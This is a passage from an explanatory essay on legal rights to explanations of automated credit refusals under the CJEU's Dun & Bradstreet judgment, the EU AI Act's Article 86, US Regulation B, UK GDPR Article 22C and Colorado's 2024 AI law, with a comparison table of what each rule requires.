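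In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation. Even if its system is complex, the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how it reached the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

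The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. They also ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests in each case. A national law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

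The judgment refers to understanding "the reasons which led to that decision", but it doesn't require normative reasons, since the agency need not show that it was right to count any particular fact. It also doesn't require the system to have motivating reasons. It mainly requires an explanation of the procedure, with enough about features for the person to see which data counted. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must also be faithful, a requirement the low-income letter would not meet, however sensible it sounded.

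Under the judgment, the scorecard applicant is supposed to learn which personal data the program used, but the shortest counterfactual leaves out the postcode. A safer letter would say that the program adds risk points for late payments, high debt and certain postcodes, adds more when late payments and high debt occur together, and would have approved the applicant if either had been absent. The bank could also enclose the formula, which is not complex.

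The judgment gives the applicant less help in finding out whether the letter is true. CK can check her personal data through a separate right of access, and the agency must explain why its actual result differed from the one it gave her. But the judges did not make the expert's year of comparison scores a general requirement. If the explanation involves trade secrets or other people's data, she may have to rely on a court or regulator to check it.

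### Europe's newer right, and when it starts

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final choice. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

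Explaining the system's role means describing how it was used in the decision procedure. "Main elements" could mean the features that mattered, the officer's reasons for the decision, or both. A good explanation for the refused applicant might be that the program scored the application 80, that the bank's limit is 50, and that an officer read the file and agreed because of the late payment and the debt. If the officer only clicked "accept", the bank should say so in its letter. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, insists that the explanation enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

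The law doesn't clearly settle when Article 86 starts to apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendments that the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament adopted that summer didn't change that date. But they postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For creditworthiness assessment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm COBALT. A bank could therefore argue that its program doesn't yet count as high-risk. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which already exists.

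The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that entered service before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank that installs its program in 2026 and makes no significant design changes may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

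### The United States, Britain and Colorado

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

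The rule's "reasons" are features. The official commentary says the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, which rules out the low-income letter. But the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must disclose a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant. A bank whose program refused everyone from a flagged postcode would have to name the postcode, but this rule wouldn't require it to justify the policy.

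The commentary allows several ways to choose the main factors. One compares the refused applicant with people who only just passed, and another with all applicants. Suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Those who just passed have 40 points, which include on average 10 for late payment, 10 for debt and 10 for postcode. The refused applicant has 20, 20 and 10, so postcode makes no difference when compared with this group. Across all applicants, the average for postcode is only 5, so the refused applicant is 5 points worse than average on postcode. Late payment and debt are the largest factors in both comparisons, so "late payment; high debt" would probably be an adequate notice.

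Britain's rule is less specific about what an explanation must contain. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, covers significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give people information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. That information could be much less than reasons. A letter telling an applicant that a program refused the application, and how to get a person to look at it again, might meet the information requirement. An applicant who wants more can use the British version of the right to information about the logic involved. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them.

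Colorado passed a broad AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 while lawmakers argued over a narrower replacement. So the date of a refusal determines what, if anything, a lender there must disclose. As passed, the law required disclosure of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how and to what degree the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data. It also gave people a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Banks under equivalent supervision could be exempt. Disclosing the source of the data is valuable because an applicant who learns where a record of a late payment came from is much closer to discovering that it belongs to someone else.

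| Rule | Kind of explanation that would satisfy it | What the refused applicant might read |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Procedure and features, possibly as a counterfactual | The program counts late payments, debt and postcode, and would have approved you without the late payment or without the debt |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Procedure, with features or the officer's motivating reasons | The program recommended refusal, and an officer agreed because of your late payment and debt |
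| US Regulation B | Features | Late payment; high debt |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Not specified | A program refused you, and you can ask for a person to review this |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Features, procedure and the source of the data | A program refused you because of a late payment, reported by this lender, and high debt |

None of these duties requires the letter to explain why a late payment or a postcode *should* count. Vredenburgh thinks people need that normative explanation in order to complain. She points out that under American employment law, employers could have to justify their methods once a troubling pattern appeared. One rule of thumb compares each group's hiring rate with four fifths of the highest group's. If an employer hired 60% of one group and 45% of another, the lower rate would be only three quarters of the higher, and the employer could have to defend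 its method. A rejected applicant who has seen only one letter can't tell whether such a pattern exists.
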